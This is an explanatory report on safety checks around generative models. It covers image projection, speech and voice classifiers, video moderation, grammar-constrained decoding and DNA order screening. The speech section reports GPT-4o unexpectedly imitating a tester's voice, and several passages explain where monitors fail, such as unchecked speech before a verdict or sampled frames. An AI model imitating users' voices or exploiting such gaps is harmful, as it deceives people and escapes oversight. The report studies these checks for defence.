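Most current image generators work on latents, where a condition on pixels has no simple form. Zampini and colleagues decode the latent during sampling, measure how far the picture is from satisfying the condition, and compute through the decoder a change to the latent that reduces this distance. They repeat this until the distance is below a chosen tolerance.

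On the porous material, their method met the porosity targets. The 2024 method's FID was more than twice that of the latent models. An ordinary latent model given the desired porosity in its prompt came within 10% of the target only 31.6% of the time. If that tolerance is acceptable, generating about three images and keeping one that passes would often work.

The method can also use a simulator in place of a formula. Zampini and colleagues generated structures that should deform in a specified way under pressure, and used engineering software to calculate their behavior. The software provides no derivatives, so they tested ten slightly altered versions of a structure at a time to estimate which changes would help. Five rounds took about two and a half minutes. The mean squared error against the target fell to 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the best previous method, and the share of physically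 invalid shapes fell from 20% to 5%. This version only approximates the projection and doesn't guarantee a usable design.

Zampini and colleagues also tried to keep Mickey Mouse out of generated pictures. No formula defines Mickey Mouse, so they trained a classifier to distinguish him from Jerry, the mouse in *Tom and Jerry*. When the classifier recognised Mickey early in denoising, the wrapper moved the sample towards the features typical of Jerry. (Jerry is also a protected character, but the experiment treated him as acceptable.)

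Even though the researchers had conditioned the ordinary model against Mickey, he appeared in 33% of its pictures, compared with 10% with the correction. FID rose only from 61.2 to 65.1. The researchers attribute the remaining 10% to the classifier's limited accuracy. The correction steers pictures toward satisfying the classifier, so it doesn't remove Mickey when the classifier misclassifies him as an acceptable mouse.

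## What does a transcript miss in speech, music and video?

A wrapper for speech or video can reuse most of the controls built for text by transcribing the output with a speech recogniser and using a text checker to compare the transcript with the policy. Developers who rely on Amazon's or OpenAI's moderation services have little choice but to do this, since neither lists support for audio. But transcription discards everything except the words, so the method works only when the harm is in the words.

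### How much carries over from text

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the safeguards around a model that takes in and produces speech directly. The card is old, but ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model of that generation until July 2026, according to Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

To find out whether the model's refusals carry over to speech, OpenAI converted the prompts from its written safety tests to audio with a speech synthesiser and ran a text classifier on transcripts of the spoken replies. The model scored 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio for avoiding unsafe replies, and 0.89 in text and 0.91 in audio for not refusing harmless requests. The refusals it had learned therefore did not depend on whether the request was typed or spoken. As an external check, OpenAI also ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked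 replies in certain high-severity categories. The card gives no separate accuracy for that check.

A synthesised prompt is a clean recording of one calm speaker. Real users mumble and interrupt, often in noisy places, and OpenAI's testers found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made GPT-4o less safe. The score of 1.0 also covers only the words of the replies, because the classifier was given only transcripts. A reply in a stranger's voice would have counted as safe if its words were harmless.

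Transcripts also contain the recogniser's mistakes. If a voice model recommends fifty milligrams of a drug and the recogniser transcribes it as fifteen, the text checker approves a different dose from the one the user heard.

### Tone, voices and sound effects

A transcript of "I know where you live" is the same whether a taxi driver says it to reassure a passenger or a stalker says it as a threat, although the context may help to tell them apart. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because it may be more evocative than the same content in writing, but the check for such speech runs on a transcript of the user's request. A footnote in the GPT-4o system card adds that these measures were not designed for wordless sounds, such as moans, screams and gunshots, though there was some evidence that GPT-4o refuses to make sound effects anyway.

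Testers also worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. OpenAI measured the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's speech on more than 3,800 people in the United States. The model's audio clips shifted their political opinions 78% as much as clips by human speakers, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with humans. The study didn't compare an emotional voice with a flat one, so it doesn't show whether the testers were right.

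A transcript may also not reveal who is speaking. OpenAI's policy lets GPT-4o name Abraham Lincoln as the source of "four score and seven years ago", whoever reads the line aloud, but requires it to refuse when a user asks which celebrity is speaking an ordinary sentence. A transcript is enough to recognise the quotation, but only the voice identifies the celebrity.

A classifier can examine the sound directly. It usually starts from a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and learns from labelled recordings which patterns belong to a scream or a gunshot. A threatening tone is harder to detect because the classifier has to judge it together with the words. OpenAI built two detectors of this general kind for GPT-4o, one for unapproved voices and one for music, but published accuracy figures only for the voice detector.

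### Matching the voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to speak in the user's voice. In one recording, it shouts "No!" then continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user, caused by a cough or a noisy car.

OpenAI's remedy was to allow only preset voices, which it made with voice actors. It trained the model to keep to the chosen voice and added a classifier that runs while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match. OpenAI has not published the classifier's design, but the standard method is simple. A neural network trained on many speakers turns a short clip into a vector, so that two clips of the same person get similar vectors even if the words differ. The operator computes a reference vector r from the approved voice. During the conversation, the wrapper repeatedly computes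 a vector eₜ from the latest few seconds of speech and stops the reply if

similarity(eₜ, r) < θ

The similarity is the cosine measure that SafeGuider applies to prompts, and θ is a threshold. Suppose the approved voice normally scores about 0.85 and θ is 0.7. If the model starts speaking in the user's voice, the score may fall to 0.5 over the next second or so and trigger the stop.

If the generated voice changes from the approved one to another, the similarity score doesn't fall at once, because the clip being checked still contains some of the approved voice. Checking shorter clips reveals the change sooner but is less reliable. Half a second of speech may contain only two syllables, and the vector used to represent the voice then reflects those particular sounds as much as the speaker. Laughter and whispering also change the vector, so an expressive model is harder to monitor than a monotonous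 one.

This check doesn't require the operator to identify whose voice the model is using, only to have recordings of a few approved voices. A list of forbidden voices would have to include everyone the model might imitate. However, a match doesn't show that the approved voice is acceptable. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offers developers a wider choice of voices and, on request, custom ones. For a custom voice, a match would confirm that the output resembles the recording on file, but somebody would still have to establish that the person in the recording agreed.

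OpenAI reports that its classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice in internal tests. Those tests included other preset voices, clips in which the model copied a voice from the prompt, and various human speakers.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Others (a sample of about 20 widely spoken ones) | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were right. The card doesn't give the number of clips, which matters because even a perfect result on 300 clips would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%.

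As with image checks, precision depends on how common violations are, and the card doesn't give the share of test conversations that contained a wrong voice. If half did, a precision of 0.96 implies a false-alarm rate of about 4%. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, about 2% of disconnections would be justified. If a tenth of the test conversations contained one, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.5%, and 18% of disconnections would be justified with the same one in 1,000 real conversations affected. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation may disconnect conversations unnecessarily when they are not in English.

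### How much speech gets out before the verdict

GPT-4o begins to answer 320 milliseconds after the user stops speaking, on average, which is about as fast as a person. Suppose a check needs two seconds of speech. If the wrapper plays the reply immediately, the user hears two seconds of it, or about five words, before the first verdict. If the wrapper holds the reply back until the check is done, and the model produces speech no faster than people hear it, the reply begins after 2.32 seconds. For a delay of D seconds, up to two:

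start of reply = 0.32 + D

unchecked speech = 2 − D

With a half-second delay, the reply therefore comes after 0.82 seconds, and 1.5 seconds of speech go unchecked. The time the check takes to run is extra.

A faster model shortens the delay needed to check speech before the user hears it. If the model generates speech at four times playback speed, the first two seconds are ready after half a second. The wrapper can check them and start playing after about 0.82 seconds in total, then check later speech while the user listens to what has already been checked. SentGuard uses the same kind of hidden buffer for text.

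The buffer works only if the model can prepare its reply in advance, as it can when it answers one complete message at a time. Newer voice models listen while they speak so that the user can interrupt them, and each moment of their output may depend on what the user did a moment before. For Moshi, a two-second buffer would hold 25 frames of speech generated before the model heard the user's latest words.

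How much the exposure matters depends on the harm. Two seconds in the wrong voice are unpleasant but seldom disastrous, while a slur or the last digits of a phone number take less than a second to say. A text service can remove a bad sentence from the screen before some users have read it, but speech can't be withdrawn once it is heard, so it helps to check the words as early as possible. In the older design with a separate synthesiser, the wrapper can check the whole text before any sound plays. In a model that predicts its words and speech together, the text may be ready only an instant before the sound.

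### Models that listen while they speak

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice models with GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. The previous voice mode answered after a silence, so a pause could trigger a response before the user had finished. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. A wrapper can no longer rely on receiving a complete request followed by a complete answer.

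OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's during a conversation. If the checks detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply in another direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show written support resources. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. This range of responses is useful when a check is based on little evidence, because a false alarm that redirects one sentence disrupts the conversation much less than one that ends the call.

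GPT-Live still works partly like the older design. It passes difficult questions to a text model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and speaks the result. The text model's own safeguards apply to those answers, but anything GPT-Live says by itself, including conversation while it waits, doesn't go through that earlier stage. Developers who build on GPT-Live-1 receive transcripts of the user's speech and the text of the replies, so they can at least add their own text checker.

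The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor in Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI tested both on difficult prompts from real conversations and on synthetic prompts that it wrote from its policies and converted to speech. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Category | Real prompts: predecessor | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: predecessor | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
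| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The fall in emotional reliance is not statistically significant. Some of the gains may be smaller than they look, because OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases that the older models had handled badly, and any new model would probably do better on those. The weaker results on real prompts about emotional reliance also fit OpenAI's explanation that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous than invented ones.

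Even these tests are largely about words, because OpenAI transcribes the recordings of real users before it generates the replies, and the synthetic prompts begin as text. They are likely to miss a user who says "I'm fine" while crying. Testers did look at child-like voices, impersonation and distorted audio, and found that GPT-Live followed the policy on voice cloning by default. They ran these tests with the system-level checks switched off, and the card gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or delay for those checks.

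Operators have to repeat such tests when a model is updated, as GPT-Live-1.1 shows. It has powered ChatGPT's voice mode for paying users since 15 October 2026 and has been available to developers since 19 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* cites an analysis that found the developers' version safer than GPT-Live-1 in eight categories and the ChatGPT version significantly worse in four. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* lists the four as sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. Mental health and emotional reliance, where a user's tone can matter as much as the words, were already among GPT-Live-1's lowest scores.

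### Music

A wrapper can transcribe a song and compare the words with a database of protected lyrics, much as it would check a written answer. OpenAI also adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations for GPT-4o. But a transcript leaves out the melody, so it can't be used to check an instrumental piece or to detect a copied tune under new lyrics.

Recognising an existing recording is largely a solved problem. A service like Shazam computes a spectrogram, keeps only its strongest points and groups them into pairs. If a song has a peak at 440 hertz and another at 660 hertz a quarter of a second later, the catalogue stores (440, 660, 0.25) with the song's name and the time at which the pair occurs. To identify an unknown clip, the service computes the clip's pairs and looks them up. A single match is weak evidence, since unrelated songs can share a pair. But if dozens of pairs match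 the same song and all place the start of the clip 60 seconds into it, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The method tolerates noise, because many of the strongest peaks survive it. Speeding the recording up by 5% turns the example into (462, 693, 0.238), which the catalogue doesn't contain. Designers can allow for small changes in speed, but the method is much less tolerant of a new performance. A music generator that reproduces a known song with other instruments and another singer creates different peaks at different times. Fingerprints are therefore better at detecting copied recordings, including those a user uploads, than copied compositions.

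To compare melodies in any key, a wrapper can record the steps between notes instead of their absolute pitch. The first six notes of "Happy Birthday" are G, G, A, G, C and B, which gives steps of 0, +2, −2, +5 and −1 semitones. But the wrapper first has to extract the tune from the full mixture of voices and instruments, and a single wrong note changes two steps. It also needs a similarity threshold. Short sequences of steps recur in thousands of songs, so blocking every short match would block a lot of original music, while requiring a long exact match would miss a tune with a few altered notes.

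Style is harder still to detect because there is no particular passage to match. Two songs can share a tempo, a drum sound and a way of singing without having one bar in common. A classifier could learn to recognise a band's style from its recordings, but it would also flag the many musicians the band influenced. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so the operator would first have to decide whether to forbid the resemblance at all. A particular singer's voice is a more definite target, and the method for matching speakers could help detect imitations of it, although singing changes a voice considerably.

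OpenAI avoided these questions in GPT-4o by blocking music altogether. It built filters to detect music in the output and, in the first limited release of the voice mode, instructed the model not to sing. Telling music from speech is far easier than telling one melody from another. The rule also stops the assistant from singing a lullaby that nobody owns, which is tolerable in a voice assistant, but a company that sells a music generator can't use it.

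### Video

Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI launched in September 2025, also produces speech and sound effects. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a wrapper that converts much of this output into forms that existing checkers can handle. The wrapper first checks the user's text and any uploaded picture. After generation, it scans video frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. A multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its policies then judges the output, alongside classifiers for child sexual abuse material.

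Checking frames one by one is essentially image moderation, and its weaknesses grow with the number of frames. A ten-second video at 24 frames a second has 240 of them. If the wrapper looks at one frame per second, a forbidden image that appears for a fifth of a second has only a 20% chance of falling on a sampled frame. Looking at all 240 frames removes that risk but creates more opportunities for false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of frames and any flagged frame blocks the video, the chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable video would be

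1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

With ten frames, the rate would be about 1%. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the classifier tends to make the same mistake on many of them. The real rate should therefore be well below 21%.

Some harms do not appear in any single frame, as with the animations of Images 2.6. A hand close to a cheek could be part of a slap or a caress, and only the movement distinguishes them. Rapidly flashing light can trigger seizures in some people, though each frame is only a bright or dark picture. If the light flashes exactly five times a second and the wrapper samples once a second, every sampled frame shows the same point in the cycle, so the light appears steady.

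A written scene description can restore some of this. "A man slaps a woman" records the movement, and a text checker can recognise the violence. But a description can also leave things out, depending on what the describing model detects. If the model writes "two people argue in a kitchen", the checker gets no information about the slap. The operator can ask for more detail, or use temporal logic to write a rule about the order of events and test the video against it, but both methods depend on a model that recognises the events correctly.

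Checking picture and sound separately can also miss what they mean together. In one video, a gunshot and a scream come from the room next to an empty kitchen. The frames contain no violence and the transcript contains no words. In another, an official-looking woman at a lectern falsely announces that polling stations close at noon. The picture and the sentence would each pass an ordinary content check, but together they do harm by showing a believable official giving voters the wrong time. A multimodal checker that receives the sound and frames together has a better chance of catching the first video. To catch the second, it would also need the correct closing time.

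OpenAI tested Sora 2's output checks by running thousands of prompts from its testers through a version of the generator without the usual safety training. The table shows the results converted into misses and false blocks.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Acceptable videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
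| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The checks missed violating videos least often in the self-harm category, but they also blocked acceptable videos most often there. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm, though the category could also be easier to recognise. All these miss rates are much lower than the image check's 12.7% in Images 2.0. That doesn't show that video is easier to moderate, because a generator without safety training probably produces more blatant violations. The card also doesn't separate harms visible in one frame from those that depend on movement or sound.

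At launch, OpenAI's Sora 2 did not turn uploaded videos into new ones or generate public figures from text, and it blocked other real people unless they had given permission through a feature called cameo. Cameo records consent, which a classifier can't detect from the pixels, but the wrapper still has to recognise that a video shows a real person. OpenAI also added stricter classifiers for videos of people who had agreed, because permission to appear in a video doesn't cover every kind of scene.

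## How far does constrained decoding control structured outputs?

Every check on speech or video has an error rate, but when a language model writes a function call or a database record, a wrapper can completely prevent one kind of error, malformed output. This is possible because the format the receiving program accepts is exactly defined, and constrained decoding enforces that definition as the model writes.

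### Writing one payment

Suppose a bank's assistant makes payments by writing a small JSON object, which another program carries out. The schema requires two fields. "to" must be one of the customer's saved payees, Anna or Ben, and "amount" must be a positive whole number. With convenient token boundaries, the wrapper permits the following:

| Text so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"to":` |
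| `{"to":` | `"Anna",` or `"Ben",` |
| `{"to":"Anna",` | `"amount":` |
| `{"to":"Anna","amount":` | a digit from 1 to 9 |
| `{"to":"Anna","amount":4` | another digit or `}` |
| `{"to":"Anna","amount":40}` | only the end of the output |

The wrapper first compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each row of the table is one state. If objects can contain other objects to any depth, the automaton also needs a stack to track open brackets. With a stack, it can handle context-free grammars, which cover JSON and much of the syntax of programming languages.

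At each step, the wrapper works out which tokens lead to a valid state and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, explain. Converting the scores to probabilities then gives the forbidden tokens zero and scales up the rest. If p(v) is the model's probability for a permitted token v, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability is

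q(v) = p(v) / Z

Suppose the customer asked to pay "my sister", and the model gives Anna a probability of 0.50, Ben 0.10, the word "my" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. Only Anna and Ben are allowed, so Z = 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, and their probabilities become 0.50 / 0.60 = 83% for Anna and 17% for Ben. The wrapper samples one of the two names, appends it, moves the automaton to the next state and repeats.

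Constrained decoding offers a stronger guarantee than any classifier can. A forbidden token has zero probability whatever the customer wrote, so there is no threshold to set or miss rate to measure. Frost's monitor also uses automata, but it can only withhold text that the model has already written. For continuous outputs, projection comes closest to the guarantee that constrained decoding gives.

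The guarantee from constrained decoding requires access to the token probabilities, so customers of a closed service depend on whatever the provider has built in. It also requires a rule that a program can check on unfinished text. Image tokens have probabilities too, but they have no fixed meaning, so nobody can write a grammar that excludes gore.

A mask also can't force the model to finish. If a field may contain text of any length, the model can repeat itself until it reaches the length limit, leaving an incomplete object. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports this repetition and finds it more often with smaller models.

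### Speed and coverage

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, and testing each one at every step would slow generation considerably. *XGrammar* (2024) reduced this work by testing most tokens in advance and, during generation, testing only those that depend on the context. It reported speedups of up to 100 times over earlier engines.

XGrammar had to compile the whole grammar before generation, which is awkward for an agent with hundreds of tools because the set of tools can change between requests and the chosen tool determines which arguments are valid. XGrammar-2 compiles parts of the grammar as needed and reuses parts that grammars share. Its developers report compilation more than six times as fast as before, with almost no added delay. Fast compilation also makes constrained decoding more useful as a control, because the bank can build a new schema for each customer with only that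 customer's payees and permitted tools. The model can't call a tool that the grammar leaves out.

Another recent method finds all the permitted tokens in one pass through the parser's stack. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that this is nearly as fast as unconstrained generation, but the method needs preparation for each combination of grammar and vocabulary, which is worthwhile only if the operator uses the grammar often.

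Masking can speed up generation. After `{"to":"Anna",` only one continuation is possible, so the wrapper can insert it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared engines on five sets of schemas. Guidance, which inserts forced text this way, took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints. Llama.cpp took 27 to 30, and Outlines took 30 to 47, plus several seconds to compile each schema.

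They also tested how many real schemas each engine could handle. The table shows three groups from a collection of 9,558 schemas: function calls, GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields, and GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields. The first three columns give the share of schemas for which the engine produced a valid object. The last column counts only the large schemas that the engine accepted.

| Engine | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 100–500 fields | 100–500 fields, accepted schemas only |
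|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | not reported | not reported |

The open engines ran with a small Llama model and a time limit, which accounts for many of Outlines' failures. OpenAI and Google used their own models, so their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI rejected most of the large schemas but produced a valid object for every one it accepted.

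Some engines accept a schema but enforce only part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules, XGrammar permitted invalid objects in 38 categories and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 categories, while XGrammar did so in only three. When a schema fails to compile, the operator at least knows that the guarantee is missing. An operator who can't be sure that an engine enforces every rule should also run an ordinary schema validator on the finished object.

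These results are from January 2025, and XGrammar has changed a lot since then. The benchmark also comes from the project that develops Guidance, the engine that did best overall.

### What the mask does to the model's choices

A mask checks only that a valid continuation exists, and ignores how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the grammar requires x as the second token. The model writes x with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Without a mask, the two valid outputs have these probabilities:

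P(Ax) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

P(Bx) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Without the mask, Ax therefore makes up about 9% of the model's valid outputs (0.009 / 0.099). With the mask, the model writes Ax 90% of the time, because both first tokens are permitted and x is forced after A. It would still do so if the probability of x after A were one in a million. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking locks in a beginning even when its most probable continuations are errors.

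In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this with a real model. They prompted Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. Then they added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The share ending in 1 then fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

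To remove the distortion, a wrapper would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a valid output without the constraint. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 and B gets 0.1 × 0.9, so A's share is the correct 9%. But that chance depends on every possible continuation, so computing it exactly is impractical for a real model.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates the chance from earlier samples. It first assumes that every permitted beginning will lead to a valid output, so the first sample is an ordinary masked one. If that sample is Ax, ASAp records that only 1% of the probability after A was valid. On the second attempt, A has a weight of 0.009 and B still has 0.1, so Ax has a probability of about 8%. Once ASAp has also sampled Bx, the probability is exactly right.

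A real grammar has far too many branches for ASAp to learn this quickly. On some of Park and colleagues' test problems, it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. It also had no consistent effect on the number of correct samples. On one programming problem it produced 1,588, compared with 12 for plain masking, but on another it produced 69, compared with 363 for plain masking.

A newer method does the learning in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,000 answers for each grammar without a mask and recorded which were valid. They then trained a small classifier to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether an answer would end up valid, and used its predictions to adjust the masked probabilities. On 14 grammars for a programming task, the KL divergence from the model's own distribution over valid answers was four to five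 times lower for the corrected outputs than for the masked ones.

One version of the method took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On average, ASAp was also further from the target than plain masking, although Özgü and colleagues had limited it to 100 samples per grammar. On a full grammar for database queries, it needed about 84 minutes for a single sample. Özgü and colleagues measured only the distribution and the speed, so their results don't show whether the answers were more often correct.

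*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards good complete answers. This training changes the weights, so an operator can't add it from outside.

According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion at a single step, also measured by KL divergence, is log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens. The distortion is 0.01 when Z is 99% and 4.6 when Z is 1%, as after A in the example. Masking therefore changes little when the model would have followed the format anyway.

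### Does the format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that requiring JSON can impair a model's reasoning, though it improved accuracy on classification tasks. In a blog post that year, Will Kurt replied that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas.

Geng and colleagues then tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks from this dispute, using a schema that put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field. None of the four engines lowered accuracy. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 80.1% without constrained decoding to between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, and accuracy on a letter puzzle rose from 50.7% to between 51.2% and 54.0%.

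Both sides can be right, because an operator who wants JSON normally asks for it in the prompt and also masks the output. Geng and colleagues appear to have asked for JSON in both conditions. If so, they measured only the effect of the mask.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax*, using ten models, four formats and tests of mathematics, science and logic. On the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the formatted answers were shorter than the models' ordinary ones, and the biggest changes in length came with the most errors. Asking for a format may lead the models to cut their reasoning short.

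Three of the four closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but a mask could still lower accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4-nano answered 88.9% of the mathematics questions correctly in free text and almost as many when asked for XML. With an XML mask, its accuracy fell by 59 points. Instead of calculating, it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A JSON mask did not lower its accuracy in mathematics. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

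Letting the model answer freely first and convert the answer afterwards recovers most of the loss. On the open-weight models, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and worsened two. The extra step roughly doubles the number of tokens. Hidden reasoning before the answer improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a draft helps because it makes the valid tokens more probable, so the mask changes the token probabilities less.

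*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that how much a required format lowers a model's score depends on how close the task is to the model's limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while the smaller Haiku scored 52.5% with a JSON instruction and 80.7% with an equally detailed one in prose. Even Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. But Haiku 4.5's scores didn't drop in Lee and colleagues' tests, so an operator can't rely on a model's general reputation and should test it on the actual task.

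### A valid payment to the wrong person

Constrained decoding can enforce an output's format, but the content can still be wrong. For example, `{"to":"Ben","amount":40}` satisfies a bank's schema even if the customer wanted to pay Anna. Similarly, a query that deletes a shop's open orders is as valid as one that deletes its cancelled orders. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores both whether the output fits the schema and whether its values are right.

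A grammar can still prevent some harm. If an assistant only needs to read a database, the operator can leave the delete command out of the grammar so that the model can't write a deletion. When some deletions are part of the job, the grammar can't determine which rows should be deleted.

Masking can also hide a mistake. In the payment example, the model gave a probability of 0.30 to "my", as in "my sister", perhaps because it had no information about which payee was the sister. Without a mask, that output would have failed to parse and the assistant could have asked the customer, but with one, the bank receives a well-formed payment to Anna or Ben. The operator can avoid this by adding a permitted value such as "unclear", which makes the assistant ask. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model about to write "89,000" may write "890000" when the mask forbids the comma.

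The usual remedy is a validator, a program that tests the values in the finished object. For a payment, it can look up the balance and the daily limit, which are not in the text. It can also compare fields, for example to check that the return date in a travel booking does not come before the departure date. This takes one comparison, whereas a grammar would need a separate rule for every departure date. For an invoice, a validator can add up the items and compare the sum with the stated total.

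If a test fails, the wrapper can send the error back to the model and have it try again, up to a fixed number of times. A validator can also keep records between calls, so it could add up a customer's transfers and catch the series of small payments that François and colleagues imagine.

No such rule can determine whether the customer meant Anna or Ben if both are saved payees and the customer can afford the amount, so the bank has to show the customer the name and amount before it sends the money. The operator of the shop's database can have the wrapper count the matching rows before it deletes them. The count would reveal an error if, for example, a request to remove three cancelled orders matched 40,000 rows.

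### Text that does not grow from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, in any order. An ordinary mask doesn't work on them because it needs all the text before the token being chosen. The wrapper instead has to check whether the remaining blanks can be filled so that the whole text is valid.

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) presents a method for this that can handle JSON and C++. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes the test. Suppose the model proposes a closing bracket for the second position while the first is still blank. The wrapper accepts the bracket only if the grammar allows at least one text with that bracket in second position, whatever comes before and after it. For the bank's schema it would reject `}` there, because no payment can be complete after two tokens. The 2025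 study reports more outputs with correct syntax and more working programs.

If a rule is simple enough for an automaton to express without a stack, a wrapper can also avoid part of the distortion. At each step, a diffusion model gives separate probabilities for every blank. Suppose two blanks must both be 0 or both be 1, and the model gives 0 a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Then 00 has a probability of 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) and 11 has a probability of 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8), so the wrapper should choose 00 in 69% of cases. Masking from left to right would choose 00 in 90% of cases.

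*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) does this calculation efficiently for long texts and guarantees that the output follows the rule. The sampling is exact only for the separate probabilities at each step, which ignore how the blanks depend on one another. The method doesn't cover context-free grammars, so it can't handle JSON objects nested to arbitrary depth. The paper also warns that someone could misuse such methods to generate valid but malicious tool calls or database queries.

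## How can designs and actions be checked when the harm appears only in use?

A wrapper can guarantee that a protein sequence contains only valid letters, but the letters don't show what the protein does. Robot commands have the same problem. "Move 4 cm forward" is harmless over an empty table and harmful if somebody's hand is in the way. Neither output contains words that a text classifier could compare with a policy, so the check has to predict what the protein would do in a living cell or what the movement would do in the room.

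### Why the check sits with the DNA supplier

A protein design has no physical effect while it is a file. To make the protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA encoding it from a synthesis company. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step a key choke point because it turns digital designs into physical instructions. A check at this step also covers designs from every generator, including open-weight models that people run without a wrapper, because the supplier receives the order no matter who or what produced the design.

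ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that suppliers who screen gene orders compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, look for anything suspicious about the buyer, and then fill, delay or reject the order. The check on the buyer adds information that isn't in the sequence, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene when a stranger does not.

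### Resemblance and function

Screening by similarity works somewhat like plagiarism detection. The software lines up the sequence a customer has ordered with each database entry, counts the matching positions and flags close matches. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sequences of 50 letters, and an exact match of that length is almost never a coincidence.

But resemblance is only a rough guide to danger. A dangerous bacterium shares many ordinary genes with its harmless relatives, so screening can wrongly block an order for one of those genes. Conversely, a protein's activity depends largely on the shape it folds into, and proteins with rather different sequences can have similar shapes and do similar things.

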